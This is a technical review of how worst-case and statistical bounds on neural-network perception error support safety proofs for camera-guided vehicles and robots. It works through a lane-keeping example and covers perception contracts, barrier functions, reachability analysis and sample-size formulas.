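# Worst-Case and Statistical Bounds on Perception Error in Closed-Loop Safety Arguments

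## The perception loop and the two kinds of error bound

Perception-based control is the steering of a machine by software that estimates the machine's situation from camera images or other rich sensor data. Lane keeping in cars is the everyday example, and researchers have also built vision-based systems that land aircraft and fly drones through gates. The estimator is usually a neural network trained on labelled images. The parts of the system that act on its estimates are older and better understood. Engineers know the controller's code and have a good model of the vehicle's physics. They can often prove that the whole system stays out of danger if they know how wrong the estimates can be, but a neural network does not come with an error bound.

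The perception error is the difference between the state the perception system reports and the true state. Engineers try to bound it in two ways. A worst-case envelope is a bound, possibly varying with the state, that the error never exceeds under a stated set of conditions. A statistical bound is inferred from samples, and the error exceeds it only with a stated probability. A safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) has to rest on one of these bounds or a mixture of them, and the choice changes which claims it can support.

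### The loop

Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, split a lane-keeping car into four functions, each feeding the next:

- sensor: z(k) = p(x(k), e)
- perception: y(k) = n(z(k)) = g(x(k)) + v(k)
- controller: u(k) = h(y(k))
- dynamics: x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

Here x is the true state (position, heading, speed), e is the environment (lighting, weather, road surface), and z is the image. The network n turns the image into an output y. It estimates a quantity whose true value is g(x), and v is the perception error. The controller turns y into a steering command u, and the dynamics turn the state and command into the next state. A run, or trajectory, is one operation of the system from start to finish. In the car that Hsieh and colleagues studied, a network called LaneNet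 receives colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, and further processing reduces each image to two numbers, the distance from the lane centre and the angle to the lane.

Engineers can write down f and h but not p, because the image depends on lighting and road surface in ways nobody fully knows. The second way of writing y avoids this problem by putting everything unknown into one term, v. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, built their method on the same rearrangement. They treat the camera and network together as a noisy "virtual sensor" and design a controller that tolerates a bounded amount of noise. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, point out that a safety proof then needs only a bound on v, not a model of the images.

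The rearrangement assumes that the network always outputs a number. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) treats missed detections and measurement noise as separate classes of error. This separation makes sense because when a network finds no lane, there is no y, and so no v to bound, unless the system substitutes a value, for instance by repeating its last estimate.

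### A running example

Take a vehicle whose state is a single number, its sideways offset x from the lane centre in metres. It must stay within ±1 m. Its offset changes by

x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k)

so with no steering the offset grows by a fifth at every step, and a vehicle that starts 10 cm off centre is over the limit after 13 steps. The camera reports y = x + v. The controller steers by u = −1.2·y, which would bring the vehicle exactly to the centre if the report were exact. Substituting gives

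x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) − 1.2·(x(k) + v(k)) = −1.2·v(k)

The vehicle's next offset is 1.2 times the latest perception error, on the opposite side, regardless of where the vehicle was in the lane. A vehicle that starts in the lane therefore stays there if and only if every error is at most 1/1.2, or about 0.83 m. No other steering rule raises that limit for a vehicle that may start anywhere in the lane.

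Real cars have more state than this and are subject to wind and steering limits. The toy model is useful because only v is uncertain, so the safety question depends only on what one can know about v.

### When an error matters

A perception error does no harm until the controller acts on it. Suppose one camera is wrong by 0.80 m on every frame. The vehicle still never leaves its lane. A second camera is wrong by 2 cm on 999 frames in a thousand and by 0.90 m on the remaining one. Its average error is nearly forty times smaller, but it puts the vehicle 1.08 m off centre.

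The usual scores for perception systems are closer to the average than to the threshold. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes the standard detection and tracking metrics for treating all errors equally, whatever their consequences. Studies of whole driving systems provide related evidence. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared prediction error on recorded data with driving in simulation and found an even weaker correlation than earlier studies had. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving methods on two benchmarks, only one of which lets a method's output affect what happens next. The average distance between planned and recorded paths had no significant correlation with driving quality (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43), while a composite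 score that accounts for safety had a strong one (ρ = 0.90). Both studies' results are consistent with the arithmetic, although eight methods are too few to rule out a relation between average distance and driving quality, and both studies score planned paths rather than perception errors.

How much error a system can tolerate may also depend on where it is. With a gentler controller in the example, u = −0.8·y, the next offset becomes 0.4·x − 0.8·v. At the lane centre, the vehicle then tolerates an error of up to 1.25 m in either direction. At the edge, with x = 1, it tolerates only 0.75 m if the error places it too near the centre, because it then steers back too weakly, but 1.75 m if the error places it too far out. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that a vehicle in mid-lane and pointing straight ahead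 can tolerate more error than one at the edge or at an angle. They therefore judge an estimate by whether the resulting action keeps the system safe, not by its distance from the truth.

### Reachable sets and perception contracts

Engineers turn a bound on v into a proof about the vehicle by computing reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time, for all permitted starting states and errors. If none of the sets for times 1 to T touches the unsafe region, the system is safe up to time T. In the example with u = −1.2·y, errors of at most 0.5 m give a reachable set from −0.6 to +0.6 m at every step after the start. Errors of up to 0.9 m widen the set to −1.08 to +1.08 m, and the proof fails because the set touches the unsafe region.

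For the toy example, these sets are exact. For realistic dynamics, the software has to enclose the true set in a larger shape that is easier to compute with, and the extra space can build up from step to step. If the computed set touches the unsafe region, the proof has failed, but the vehicle may still be safe.

A single number b is a blunt instrument when the tolerable error varies with the state. A perception contract is more flexible: it is a map M from each true state to a set of allowed perception outputs, such that the closed loop is safe whenever outputs stay in the set. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions over a stated set of states and a stated set of environments:

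- Conformance: for every one of those states x and environments e, the output of the real perception system lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if one removes the real perception system and lets any output in M(x) occur instead, the closed loop still meets its safety requirement.

Together these prove the real system safe if the specified states include every state it reaches, because the correctness proof then covers each of its steps. According to Li and colleagues, a very crude guess at the reachable states is enough to start with, and one can then use the contract to prove a much tighter bound on them. This addresses the apparent circularity of having to know roughly where the system goes in order to prove where it goes.

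*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a one-step version. It requires a set R of safe states such that, from any state x in R, every output in M(x) leads to a next state that is also in R. A system that starts in R then never leaves it. In the running example, R is the interval from −1 to +1, M(x) is the interval from x − 0.83 to x + 0.83, and the substitution above is the correctness proof. Li, Ji and colleagues have since extended the idea from staying within bounds to settling towards a target.

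The contract also depends heavily on the requirement placed on the vehicle. If the vehicle must never end a step further from the centre than it began, the tolerable error is |x|/1.2, which falls to zero at the centre of the lane. Hsieh and colleagues saw this effect with LaneNet. They required that a measure of tracking error never increase, and the outputs their proof allowed matched the network's real outputs worst around the lane centre, where the car was safest. Astorga and colleagues avoid the problem by relaxing the requirement near the centre.

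Software can check correctness, because the controller, the dynamics and M all exist in symbols or code. Hsieh and colleagues did so with CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs. Conformance, by contrast, concerns a physical camera. Making M large enough always secures conformance, but correctness then fails. Astorga and colleagues hold that conformance cannot be formally proved, because there is no formal account of which images correspond to which true states. However, Li and colleagues describe earlier work on aircraft landing that derived such an account from the geometry of the camera. That work gave strong guarantees but required expert effort specific to a single application.

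The aircraft-landing study by Li and colleagues also shows why the set of environments belongs in the statement. Their network finds key points on the runway, but it failed in one range of conditions where the ambient light was close to normal. Glare from the low sun made the runway too bright for the network to pick out the points. Their algorithm removed that range from the environments the contract covers, so the proof does not apply under those conditions.

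Partial conformance can leave safety violations uncorrected. Miao and colleagues used a contract learned from data to try to correct perception errors during operation in 45 simulated driving scenarios that had ended in safety violations. They prevented the violations in 33 scenarios and attribute the 12 failures to outputs that the learned contract did not cover.

### Two statements about the error

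For a single bound b, the worst-case envelope is the statement

for every state and environment, |v| ≤ b

and the statistical bound is the statement

P(|v| ≤ b) ≥ 1 − ε

The worst-case statement involves no probability. It covers every frame possible under the stated conditions, including frames no camera has taken, so a single larger error makes it false. The statistical statement allows larger errors if they are rare enough. But it depends on P, the distribution from which the cases come, so someone has to decide how often fog, dusk and worn lane markings appear in the sample. Hsieh and colleagues caution against reading the share of sampled outputs that fit their model as a probability that the system is safe, since that would require knowing how the sampling relates to the states and environments the vehicle meets.

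With b = 0.83 m in both statements, the worst-case statement, after the substitution above, implies that the vehicle never leaves its lane in the stated conditions. The statistical statement with ε = 0.001 implies that a newly drawn frame has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of pushing the vehicle out. The chance over a whole run can be much higher. If errors on different frames were independent and each frame had the full one-in-a-thousand chance of an excessive error, a run of 1,000 frames would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one.

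For this reason, Geng and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the error stays within its bound at every step of a run, from 0 to T. Single-frame bounds can give the same guarantee if each frame is allowed only an equal share of α, even when errors are not independent. To keep the chance that any of 1,000 frames exceeds its bound to 1%, each frame may exceed its bound with probability at most one in 100,000. Geng and colleagues note that bounds obtained this way become too loose to be practical as runs get longer.

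There is a second probability, and people often confuse it with the first. The violation rate is the probability that a newly drawn case breaks the bound. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody knows P. What engineers have is a data set, from which they can derive a bound and a ceiling on its violation rate, and any data set can be unrepresentative by bad luck. Confidence is the probability, over the drawing of the data, that the stated guarantee is true. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, keep the two apart in their notation. With V for the violation rate and N independent samples, their guarantee has the form

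Pᴺ(V > ε) ≤ β

where V concerns the next case and Pᴺ concerns the N cases already collected. The confidence is 1 − β, and β is typically tiny, around 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. A guarantee of this form is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct": "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the violation rate.

A guarantee with 99.9% confidence therefore does not make a system 99.9% safe. In the landing study, Li and colleagues asked for a contract that would hold for 90% of outputs, with 99.9% confidence. One output in ten could violate the contract without contradicting the guarantee. They then simulated 30 landings in the environments they had kept. All 30 met the safety requirement, but one left the computed reachable set, which could not have happened if every output had satisfied the contract.

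Confidence is also much the cheaper of the two to improve. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) gives a sufficient number of samples for one widely used method as

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + n)

where n is the number of quantities chosen from the data. For a single bound b, n is 1. A violation rate of 1% with β at one in a thousand takes 1,582 samples. Lowering β to one in a million raises that to 2,964, less than double. Lowering the violation rate to 0.1% instead, with β back at one in a thousand, takes 15,816. A very high confidence figure is thus no sign that violations are rare.

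### The question at issue

Much of the literature proves properties of the closed loop that depend on an assumption about perception. *VISION-SLS* (2026) offers "hard guarantees on safety given a valid overbound" on the perception error. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes sound bounds on the states a closed loop can reach, using a learned surrogate in place of the camera and its network. The result applies to the real vehicle only to the extent that the surrogate covers the real outputs. Geng and colleagues criticize earlier work for choosing its noise bound by hand, because an unjustified bound cannot support a formal guarantee.

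For the vehicle in the example, the condition is |v| ≤ 0.83 m. The dispute is over whether anyone can establish that it holds for every state and environment a real camera will meet, or only with probability 1 − ε for cases resembling those already sampled. It is also over what an engineer may then claim about the vehicle.

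## The case for worst-case error envelopes

Suppose an engineer has established that the camera in the lane-keeping example is never wrong by more than 0.5 m, in any state and under any of the stated conditions. After its first step, the vehicle then stays within 0.6 m of the lane centre, however many steps it takes, and the argument doesn't require an estimate of how often it rains. Defenders of worst-case envelopes want safety arguments to have this form. Finding such a bound is a separate and harder problem than using it.

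In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues identify the lack of deterministic guarantees for perception as one obstacle to using neural networks in safety-critical systems. They say most earlier work deals with either perception or control alone. They propose to bound the network's output and then use that bound to prove that the controlled system is safe.

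An envelope suits this division of labour because it holds in every state within its range, however the vehicle got there. Engineers can replace the controller, redo the proof about the controller and keep the envelope. Sampled error rates do not carry over so easily because, as Dean and colleagues point out, a new controller takes the vehicle to different places, so the camera records a different mix of images from those in the data.

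A worst-case proof also allows the errors to follow any pattern inside the bound. They may last for an hour, depend on the vehicle's position or always push it the wrong way. Papers often describe an adversary who picks each error with full knowledge of the controller. In conditions such as fog, errors are often correlated because consecutive frames look alike, and a network that misreads one will often misread the next in the same direction. The proof covers these errors without a model of how they are correlated.

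Another argument is that low error rates are not enough to guarantee safety. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, construct a camera that reports position exactly throughout a bounded region except at a single point. At that point, and everywhere outside the region, it reports zero. They give an unstable vehicle a path through the bad point, where the wrong report sends the vehicle out of the region for good. The chance of landing on that exact point at random is zero, so no average or error rate would reveal the fault. The example is contrived, since they chose the path to hit that point, but a guarantee that covers every case has to rule out such failures.

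### Robust control of a linear system

In robust control, a branch of control engineering, engineers design for the worst disturbance of a stated size instead of a typical one. The simplest setting is a linear system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the command and outside disturbances. The effect of perception errors is then also a weighted sum, and engineers can calculate the worst case from the weights.

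With the gentler controller from the running example, u = −0.8·y, the next offset is 0.4·x − 0.8·v, so the latest error has weight 0.8, the one before it 0.32 and the one before that 0.128. In the worst case, all errors have size b and the same sign, and the size of the offset approaches 0.8/(1 − 0.4)·b ≈ 1.33·b. Independent errors spread evenly between −b and b would largely cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) offset would be only about 0.5·b.

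The error gain G is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the error never exceeds b, the vehicle never strays further than d + G·b from its intended path, where d is how far it would stray with perfect perception. L1 control chooses the controller that minimizes the worst-case deviation and steering effort. Dean and colleagues prefer it to the more common design for Gaussian noise because perception errors are not Gaussian.

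Their theorem handles a more realistic envelope, one that widens as the vehicle moves away from the states in its training data. It joins two inequalities:

- error ≤ R + S·(distance from the nearest training state)
- distance ≤ d + G·(largest error)

R is the largest error on the training data, and S is a limit on how fast the error grows with distance. In the second line, d is now the distance from the training data that the vehicle would reach with perfect perception. Small distances keep errors small, and small errors keep distances small. Substituting the second line into the first gives

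largest error ≤ (R + S·d)/(1 − S·G)

provided that S·G is less than 1. The first inequality holds only within some radius r of the training data, so one must also check that the resulting distance is no more than r.

With the original controller, u = −1.2·y, the error gain is 1.2. Suppose all the training data come from the lane centre, the error there is at most 0.1 m, and it grows by at most 0.5 m per metre of offset. Then S·G is 0.6, the error never exceeds 0.25 m, and a vehicle that starts at the centre stays within 0.3 m of it. If the error can grow by 0.9 m per metre instead, S·G is 1.08, the formula gives no bound, and no bound exists. The worst errors can push a vehicle that starts at the exact centre out of its lane in seven steps, because each error moves it to a place where the next can be larger.

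For some systems, the condition S·G < 1 is no stricter than necessary. Dean and colleagues describe a class of systems in which, whenever the condition fails, some error function with slope S makes the loop unstable. The running example belongs to this class. An error of v = S·x makes the next offset −1.2·S·x, so the offset decays to zero only if S is below 1/1.2.

The method was also tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, using 800 by 600 pixel dashboard images from a vehicle following a fixed loop. One perception system was a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images, and another matched each image against about 200 reference images with known positions. Over 200 runs, controllers designed with the extra condition stayed near the training data, while those designed without it drifted away until perception failed. The second group included an ordinary L1 controller, which was designed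 for worst-case noise but lacked the requirement to stay where the noise bound was valid. The vehicle's motion in these tests was very simple, though, and the image-matching system may break the smoothness assumption when matching fails, so its good results go beyond what the theorem guarantees.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

Many machines are not linear, even approximately, over the range in which they have to be safe. For these, engineers often use a control barrier function: a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller has to keep h from falling too fast. Its rate of change splits into a part a(x), which happens whatever the controller does, and a part c(x)·u due to the command. The barrier condition is

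a(x) + c(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. A safety filter takes whatever command the ordinary controller wants and replaces it with the nearest one that meets the condition.

The filter has to know x, and a vehicle with a camera has only an estimate x̂. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the estimate is never further than ε from the truth and subtract a margin:

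a(x̂) + c(x̂)·u − ε·(L_a + L_α + L_c·‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

L_a, L_α and L_c are Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a(x), α(h(x)) and c(x) can change per unit change in the state. The true state is at most ε from the estimate, so moving from one to the other can worsen the condition by no more than the margin. Any command that passes the stricter test at x̂ therefore passes the ordinary test at x, and the usual safety proof applies. When ε is zero, the two tests are the same. The margin includes the factor ‖u‖ because an error in the state estimate can matter more when the command is larger.

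A continuous-time version of the lane example makes the margin concrete. Let the offset change at the rate 0.2·x + u, and take h = 1 − x for the right-hand edge with α(h) = h. The ordinary condition is u ≤ 1 − 1.2·x. In the robust version it becomes u ≤ 1 − 1.2·x̂ − 1.2·ε, exactly as if the vehicle were ε closer to the edge than the camera reports. The left-hand edge sets a matching lower limit on u. A command can satisfy both only if ε is at most 0.83 m. With a larger error the vehicle might be near either edge, and no command is right for both. (A steeper α would raise the limit, at the price of harder steering near the edge.)

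Dean and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over without constant correction. The safe set limited its pitch angle and pitch rate. In one test, they added a constant error of 0.2 to the measured pitch angle. From the same starting point, the standard filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter, with ε = 0.2, kept it inside. In a second test, a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and pitch, and the outcome was the same.

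These are single simulated runs, and they fall slightly short of the theorem's conditions. In the second test, the largest estimation error with the robust filter was 0.201, just over the assumed 0.2, so strictly the theorem did not apply. The paper estimates the Lipschitz constants from points on a grid instead of proving them. It also notes that engineers often let the filter break the condition, with a large penalty, so that it can always output a command, and that this relaxed filter does not necessarily enforce safety. None of this affects the mathematics, but a safety case would have to address each point.

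More fundamentally, the stricter condition may be impossible to meet. Dean and colleagues derive a tolerable error for each state, which is large where the command has a strong effect on h or the system's natural motion is already safe, and small where neither is true. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) object in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that a suitable barrier function may not exist if the error bound is too large. The theory also assumes that one measurement determines the whole state. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) observe in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* that this excludes quantities such as velocity, which a system has to estimate over time. In their method, the network outputs only the part of the state visible in an image, and a second estimator infers the rest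 from successive outputs. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) builds on the measurement-robust approach, which it describes as giving safety under "static, bounded perception errors", and aims to adapt to measurements unlike those in the training data.

### Perception error as an opposing player

Unlike the barrier-function method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability doesn't require someone to find a barrier function first. For each starting state on a grid, it calculates how close to failure the worst possible sequence of errors could bring the system. Lin and colleagues apply it to perception in a framework called RoVer-CoRe.

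Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, counted as negative once the system has failed. Let V_k(x) be the lowest value of l that an adversary can force between step k and the final step T. At the end there is no time left, so V_T(x) = l(x). The computer then works backwards:

V_k(x) = min{ l(x), min over allowed v of V_{k+1}(next state) }

where the next state is the one that results when the controller acts on the estimate x + v. If V_0(x) is positive, no sequence of errors within the bound leads from x to failure. If it is zero or negative, some sequence does, and the calculation also yields that sequence, which an engineer can study. (Lin and colleagues solve the continuous-time equivalent and allow for other disturbances as well.)

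In the running example, l(x) is 1 − |x|, the distance to the nearer lane edge. With u = −1.2·y and errors up to b, the adversary can always force an offset of 1.2·b at the next step, so V_0(x) is the smaller of 1 − |x| and 1 − 1.2·b. For b = 0.5 m, every vehicle that starts in the lane keeps a positive margin of up to 0.4 m. For b = 0.9 m, V_0(x) is at most −0.08 m for every starting position.

Standard Hamilton-Jacobi analysis models a game between a disturbance and a controller that receives the true state, so it does not cover a controller that receives only an estimate. Lin and colleagues fix the controller in advance, so that only the adversary has choices to make. For a simple controller, they can find the worst error exactly. For a neural-network controller, they compute a range containing every command it could give under any allowed error, and let the adversary choose from that range.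 The adversary can then choose commands that no real error would cause, so the result is cautious but still sound.

Lin and colleagues first consider an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s on a runway that extends 10 m to each side of the centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing. They set bounds that covered a chosen share of the network's errors on simulated test images. Starting on the centreline, the aircraft was safe for 20 seconds against every error sequence within the bounds up to a coverage of 0.9968, but not at 0.997. Other settings of the same controller remained safe at 0.997, and the worst-case paths showed what was wrong with some of the unsafe ones. One setting reacted so strongly to a misjudged offset that it steered the aircraft off the runway. The proof covers the worst case only within the bounds, which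 exclude about three in a thousand errors even on the test images.

The second case is a lunar rover that moves at 1 m/s among obstacles in the dark. With its headlights off, its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second along each axis, and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second. Switching on the lights resets both errors to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover could safely drive without lights from each state, and used the result to set a rule for when to switch them on. Under worst-case errors, the rover collided from several starting points when the lights stayed off. With the rule, it avoided collisions from the same points and used the lights only when necessary.

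The rover also provides the best evidence that random testing can miss what a worst-case calculation finds. For each grid state, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with errors drawn at random from within the bounds. The simulations missed many states from which some allowed sequence of errors led to a collision. More runs would probably not have helped, since the results had settled after a tenth of them. Random draws rarely produce a long series of errors in the same direction. This counts against random testing only if real errors do not behave like independent draws, which is probably the case for a rover whose position estimate drifts.

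Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a verification tool that encloses the reachable states in simple shapes. On a simplified rover problem, the set of starting states that NNV could not verify as safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. Their method's grid also limits how many dimensions it can handle. The rover calculation used 100 points in each of four dimensions, or 100 million in all, and a fifth dimension at the same resolution would multiply the total by 100. The researchers list scalability among the problems for future work.

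### The form of the theorem

The three methods use different mathematics, but each result takes the form of a perception contract that allows any output within b(x) of the true value. Conformance means that the error stays within b(x) for every state in a region D and every environment in a set E. Correctness means that a system starting from any permitted state cannot leave D or enter the unsafe region as long as errors stay within b(x). If both hold, every run in E is safe. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) states the general principle behind this step, which is that if a model's reachable set encloses the real system's at every step, the real system cannot reach anything the model cannot. The conclusion involves no probability because neither condition does. If the envelope fails at even one state in D,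 the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the vehicle.

A worst-case conclusion is as certain for a long run as for a short one. A proof that the system cannot leave a given set in one step covers runs of any length. By contrast, a small chance of an excessive error on each frame can add up over a long run. The aircraft result covers only 20 seconds because the calculation stopped there. Extending it would take more computation and might reveal more starting states that fail, but it would not reduce confidence in those that pass.

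Like perception contracts, error envelopes seem circular, because an envelope has to hold on states that engineers compute from the envelope. In discrete time the reasoning is not circular, because engineers can take the steps in order without assuming anything about later states. The starting state is in D by assumption, so the first error is within its bound. That limits where the system can be at step 1. If all those states are in D, the second error is within its bound too, and so on.

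Continuous time has no next step to move to, so engineers guess a set that might contain the reachable states. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) describes the procedure for a closely related problem, where the error comes from approximating a nonlinear system by a linear one. The software bounds the error over the guessed set and computes the reachable states from that bound. If they all lie inside the set, the software accepts the guess; otherwise it enlarges the set and tries again. The reasoning is sound because the system starts well inside the set, the error bound holds until the system leaves, and while the bound holds the system cannot get far enough to leave.

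The guess can be crude. In the lane example, where the error is at most 0.1 m plus half the offset, guessing that the vehicle stays within 0.8 m of the centre limits the error to 0.5 m. The next offset is then at most 0.6 m, which is inside the guess. Repeating the calculation from 0.6 m gives 0.48 m, then about 0.41 m, and the bounds converge to the 0.3 m found earlier. A guess of 0.2 m fails because it allows an offset of 0.24 m, but enlarging it to 0.35 m works. If the error can grow by 0.9 m per metre of offset, every guess fails, however large. A bad guess can leave the engineer without a proof, but it cannot lead to a false conclusion.

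Newer methods build this check into path planning. Chou and colleagues define a trusted domain, a region near the data where their error bound holds with high probability. The bound isn't certain because they estimate it from samples. Around each planned path, they compute a tube containing every state the system could reach under the worst error. Their planner accepts only paths whose tubes stay inside the domain and clear of obstacles. In simulations with a car, a quadrotor and a robot arm, their method was safe, while methods that ignored the domain or the estimation errors could be unsafe.

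*VISION-SLS* extends the linear approach to nonlinear systems by planning a path and a feedback controller together. A wider tube permits larger errors, which in turn require a wider tube, so the optimizer must find a tube that is wide enough at each moment to contain the errors it permits. Because the envelope varies with the state, the planner can also favor routes where the camera is more accurate. On a standard test with well-lit and dark areas, it detoured through the light and arrived with less uncertainty.

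In 750 simulated runs of a car steered from overhead images, the method broke a safety constraint in 1.6% of runs. A controller designed as if perception were perfect did so in 6.5%, and one that planned for uncertainty but left no safety margin in 56%. The theorem guarantees no violations when its conditions hold, so at least one condition must have failed in those 1.6% of runs. The envelope is an obvious candidate, because the fitting procedure penalized errors above the curve but did not forbid them.

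## The case for statistical error bounds

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes two views of system safety. On the "binary" view, engineers can operate a system with confidence once they have worked out the boundary between what it can and cannot handle. On the "probabilistic" view, the boundary of a complex system is too blurred to draw, so engineers should measure how likely the system is to fail. Bensalem and colleagues take the probabilistic view of systems with learned components. They think the binary view may hold mainly for traditional systems, whose behaviour is simpler and more predictable.

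A worst-case envelope reflects a binary view of safety, which seeks to rule out failure altogether. Bensalem and colleagues call such deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They also report that, as of 2023, methods for computing bounds on a neural network's behaviour could handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in real systems had millions. They doubt that a faultless network exists for any real application. Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional program is "possibly perfect", but failures of neural networks are too easy to find for that argument to apply to them.

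These obstacles are practical and don't prove that a worst-case bound is impossible. The aircraft-landing work overcame some of them for one application by deriving its image model from camera geometry. Geng and colleagues explain that this approach is hard to extend because physical sensor models miss effects such as reflected laser pulses, and a network trained to imitate the sensor may not do so faithfully.

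Sampling doesn't require a sensor model, because an engineer only has to run the perception system on cases with known true states and record the errors. The number of cases required doesn't depend on the size of the network or the resolution of the images. The result also corresponds to a familiar reliability measure. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a classifier's error rate, weighted by how often each input occurs in use, is equivalent to the probability of failure on demand, which is used in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508.

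Suppose an engineer takes the lane-keeping vehicle on 1,000 separate drives, picks one frame at random from each, and measures the camera's error against a reliable reference. The largest error is 0.62 m, below the 0.83 m at which the vehicle leaves its lane. Different methods support different conclusions about the next frame, but every method here assumes that it comes from the same source as the first 1,000.

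### Counting violations of a fixed bound

The simplest approach is to fix the bound in advance, here at 0.83 m, and count how often the error exceeds it. Let V be the true violation rate and V̂ the share of violations among N independent frames. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample understates the true rate by γ or more:

P(V − V̂ ≥ γ) ≤ exp(−2Nγ²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to β, so that the confidence is 1 − β, and solving for N gives

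N = ln(1/β) / (2γ²)

For a gap of one percentage point at 99.9% confidence, the formula requires 34,539 samples. Li and colleagues used it for their landing contract and rounded up to 40,000. To claim 90% conformance, they needed at least 91% in the sample. For a drone that flies through gates, they accepted a gap of two points and 99% confidence, which required only about 5,800 samples. Doubling the gap divides the number of samples by four, and the lower confidence accounts for the rest of the reduction.

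A sample with no violations supports a much stronger conclusion. If the violation rate is at least ε, the chance that N independent frames all stay within the bound is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. The engineer therefore needs

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β

For a 1% violation rate at 99.9% confidence, 688 frames are enough, a fiftieth of Hoeffding's number.

The numbers differ so much because Hoeffding's formula has to work for every possible violation rate. The standard deviation of V̂ is √(V(1 − V)/N), which is five times as large at V = 50% as at V = 1%. It is proportional to 1/√N, so halving the gap takes four times as many frames, which is why the formula contains 1/γ². The clean-sample calculation depends on N·ε, the average number of violations that a camera with violation rate ε would produce in N frames. When N·ε is about seven, the chance of seeing no violations is about one in a thousand, whatever ε is, so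 N grows only as 1/ε. Lowering the ceiling from 1% to 0.1% takes 6,905 clean frames, against about 3.5 million under Hoeffding's formula. For the 1,000 frames in the example, the ceiling on the violation rate is 0.69% by the clean-sample calculation and 5.9% by Hoeffding's.

Demanding a clean sample has a drawback: good cameras often fail. A camera with a true violation rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, has only a 50% chance of getting through 688 frames without a violation. The Clopper-Pearson bound therefore extends the exact calculation to any number of violations. Let B(k, N, ε) be the chance of seeing k violations or fewer in N frames when the true rate is ε:

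B(k, N, ε) = Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of N. If the engineer sees k violations, the ceiling on V is the value of ε at which B(k, N, ε) = β. With k = 0 this is the clean-sample formula. With one violation, a ceiling of 1% takes 920 frames instead of 688.

Multiplicative Chernoff bounds measure the gap as a fraction of V instead of in percentage points:

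P(V̂ ≤ (1 − η)·V) ≤ exp(−η²·N·V/2)

A clean sample corresponds to η = 1, which gives N = 2·ln(1/β)/ε, or 1,382 frames for the 1% ceiling. This sample size grows as 1/ε, like the exact one, but is about twice as large. Other versions of the Chernoff bound are tighter but need a computer to solve. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes tests for language models, uses one to put the rate of ridiculous answers below 0.052% with fewer than 10,000 samples. Hoeffding's formula would require more than five million samples for that ceiling at 95% confidence.

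For a simple count, there is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a proof that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) replaced Hoeffding's inequality in a family of verification algorithms and made other improvements, which together cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

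Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that many verification tools use intervals that miss the true value more often than they should. One is the textbook Wald interval, V̂ ± z·√(V̂(1 − V̂)/N), where z depends on the confidence level. If no frame breaks the error bound, the Wald interval has zero width, so even ten clean frames would imply that violations never happen. The Wilson interval is better, but it can also miss the true value too often when the rate is near zero, which is where a safety argument needs it. For that reason, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson intervals to bound perception error rates, accepting wider intervals in return for guaranteed coverage.

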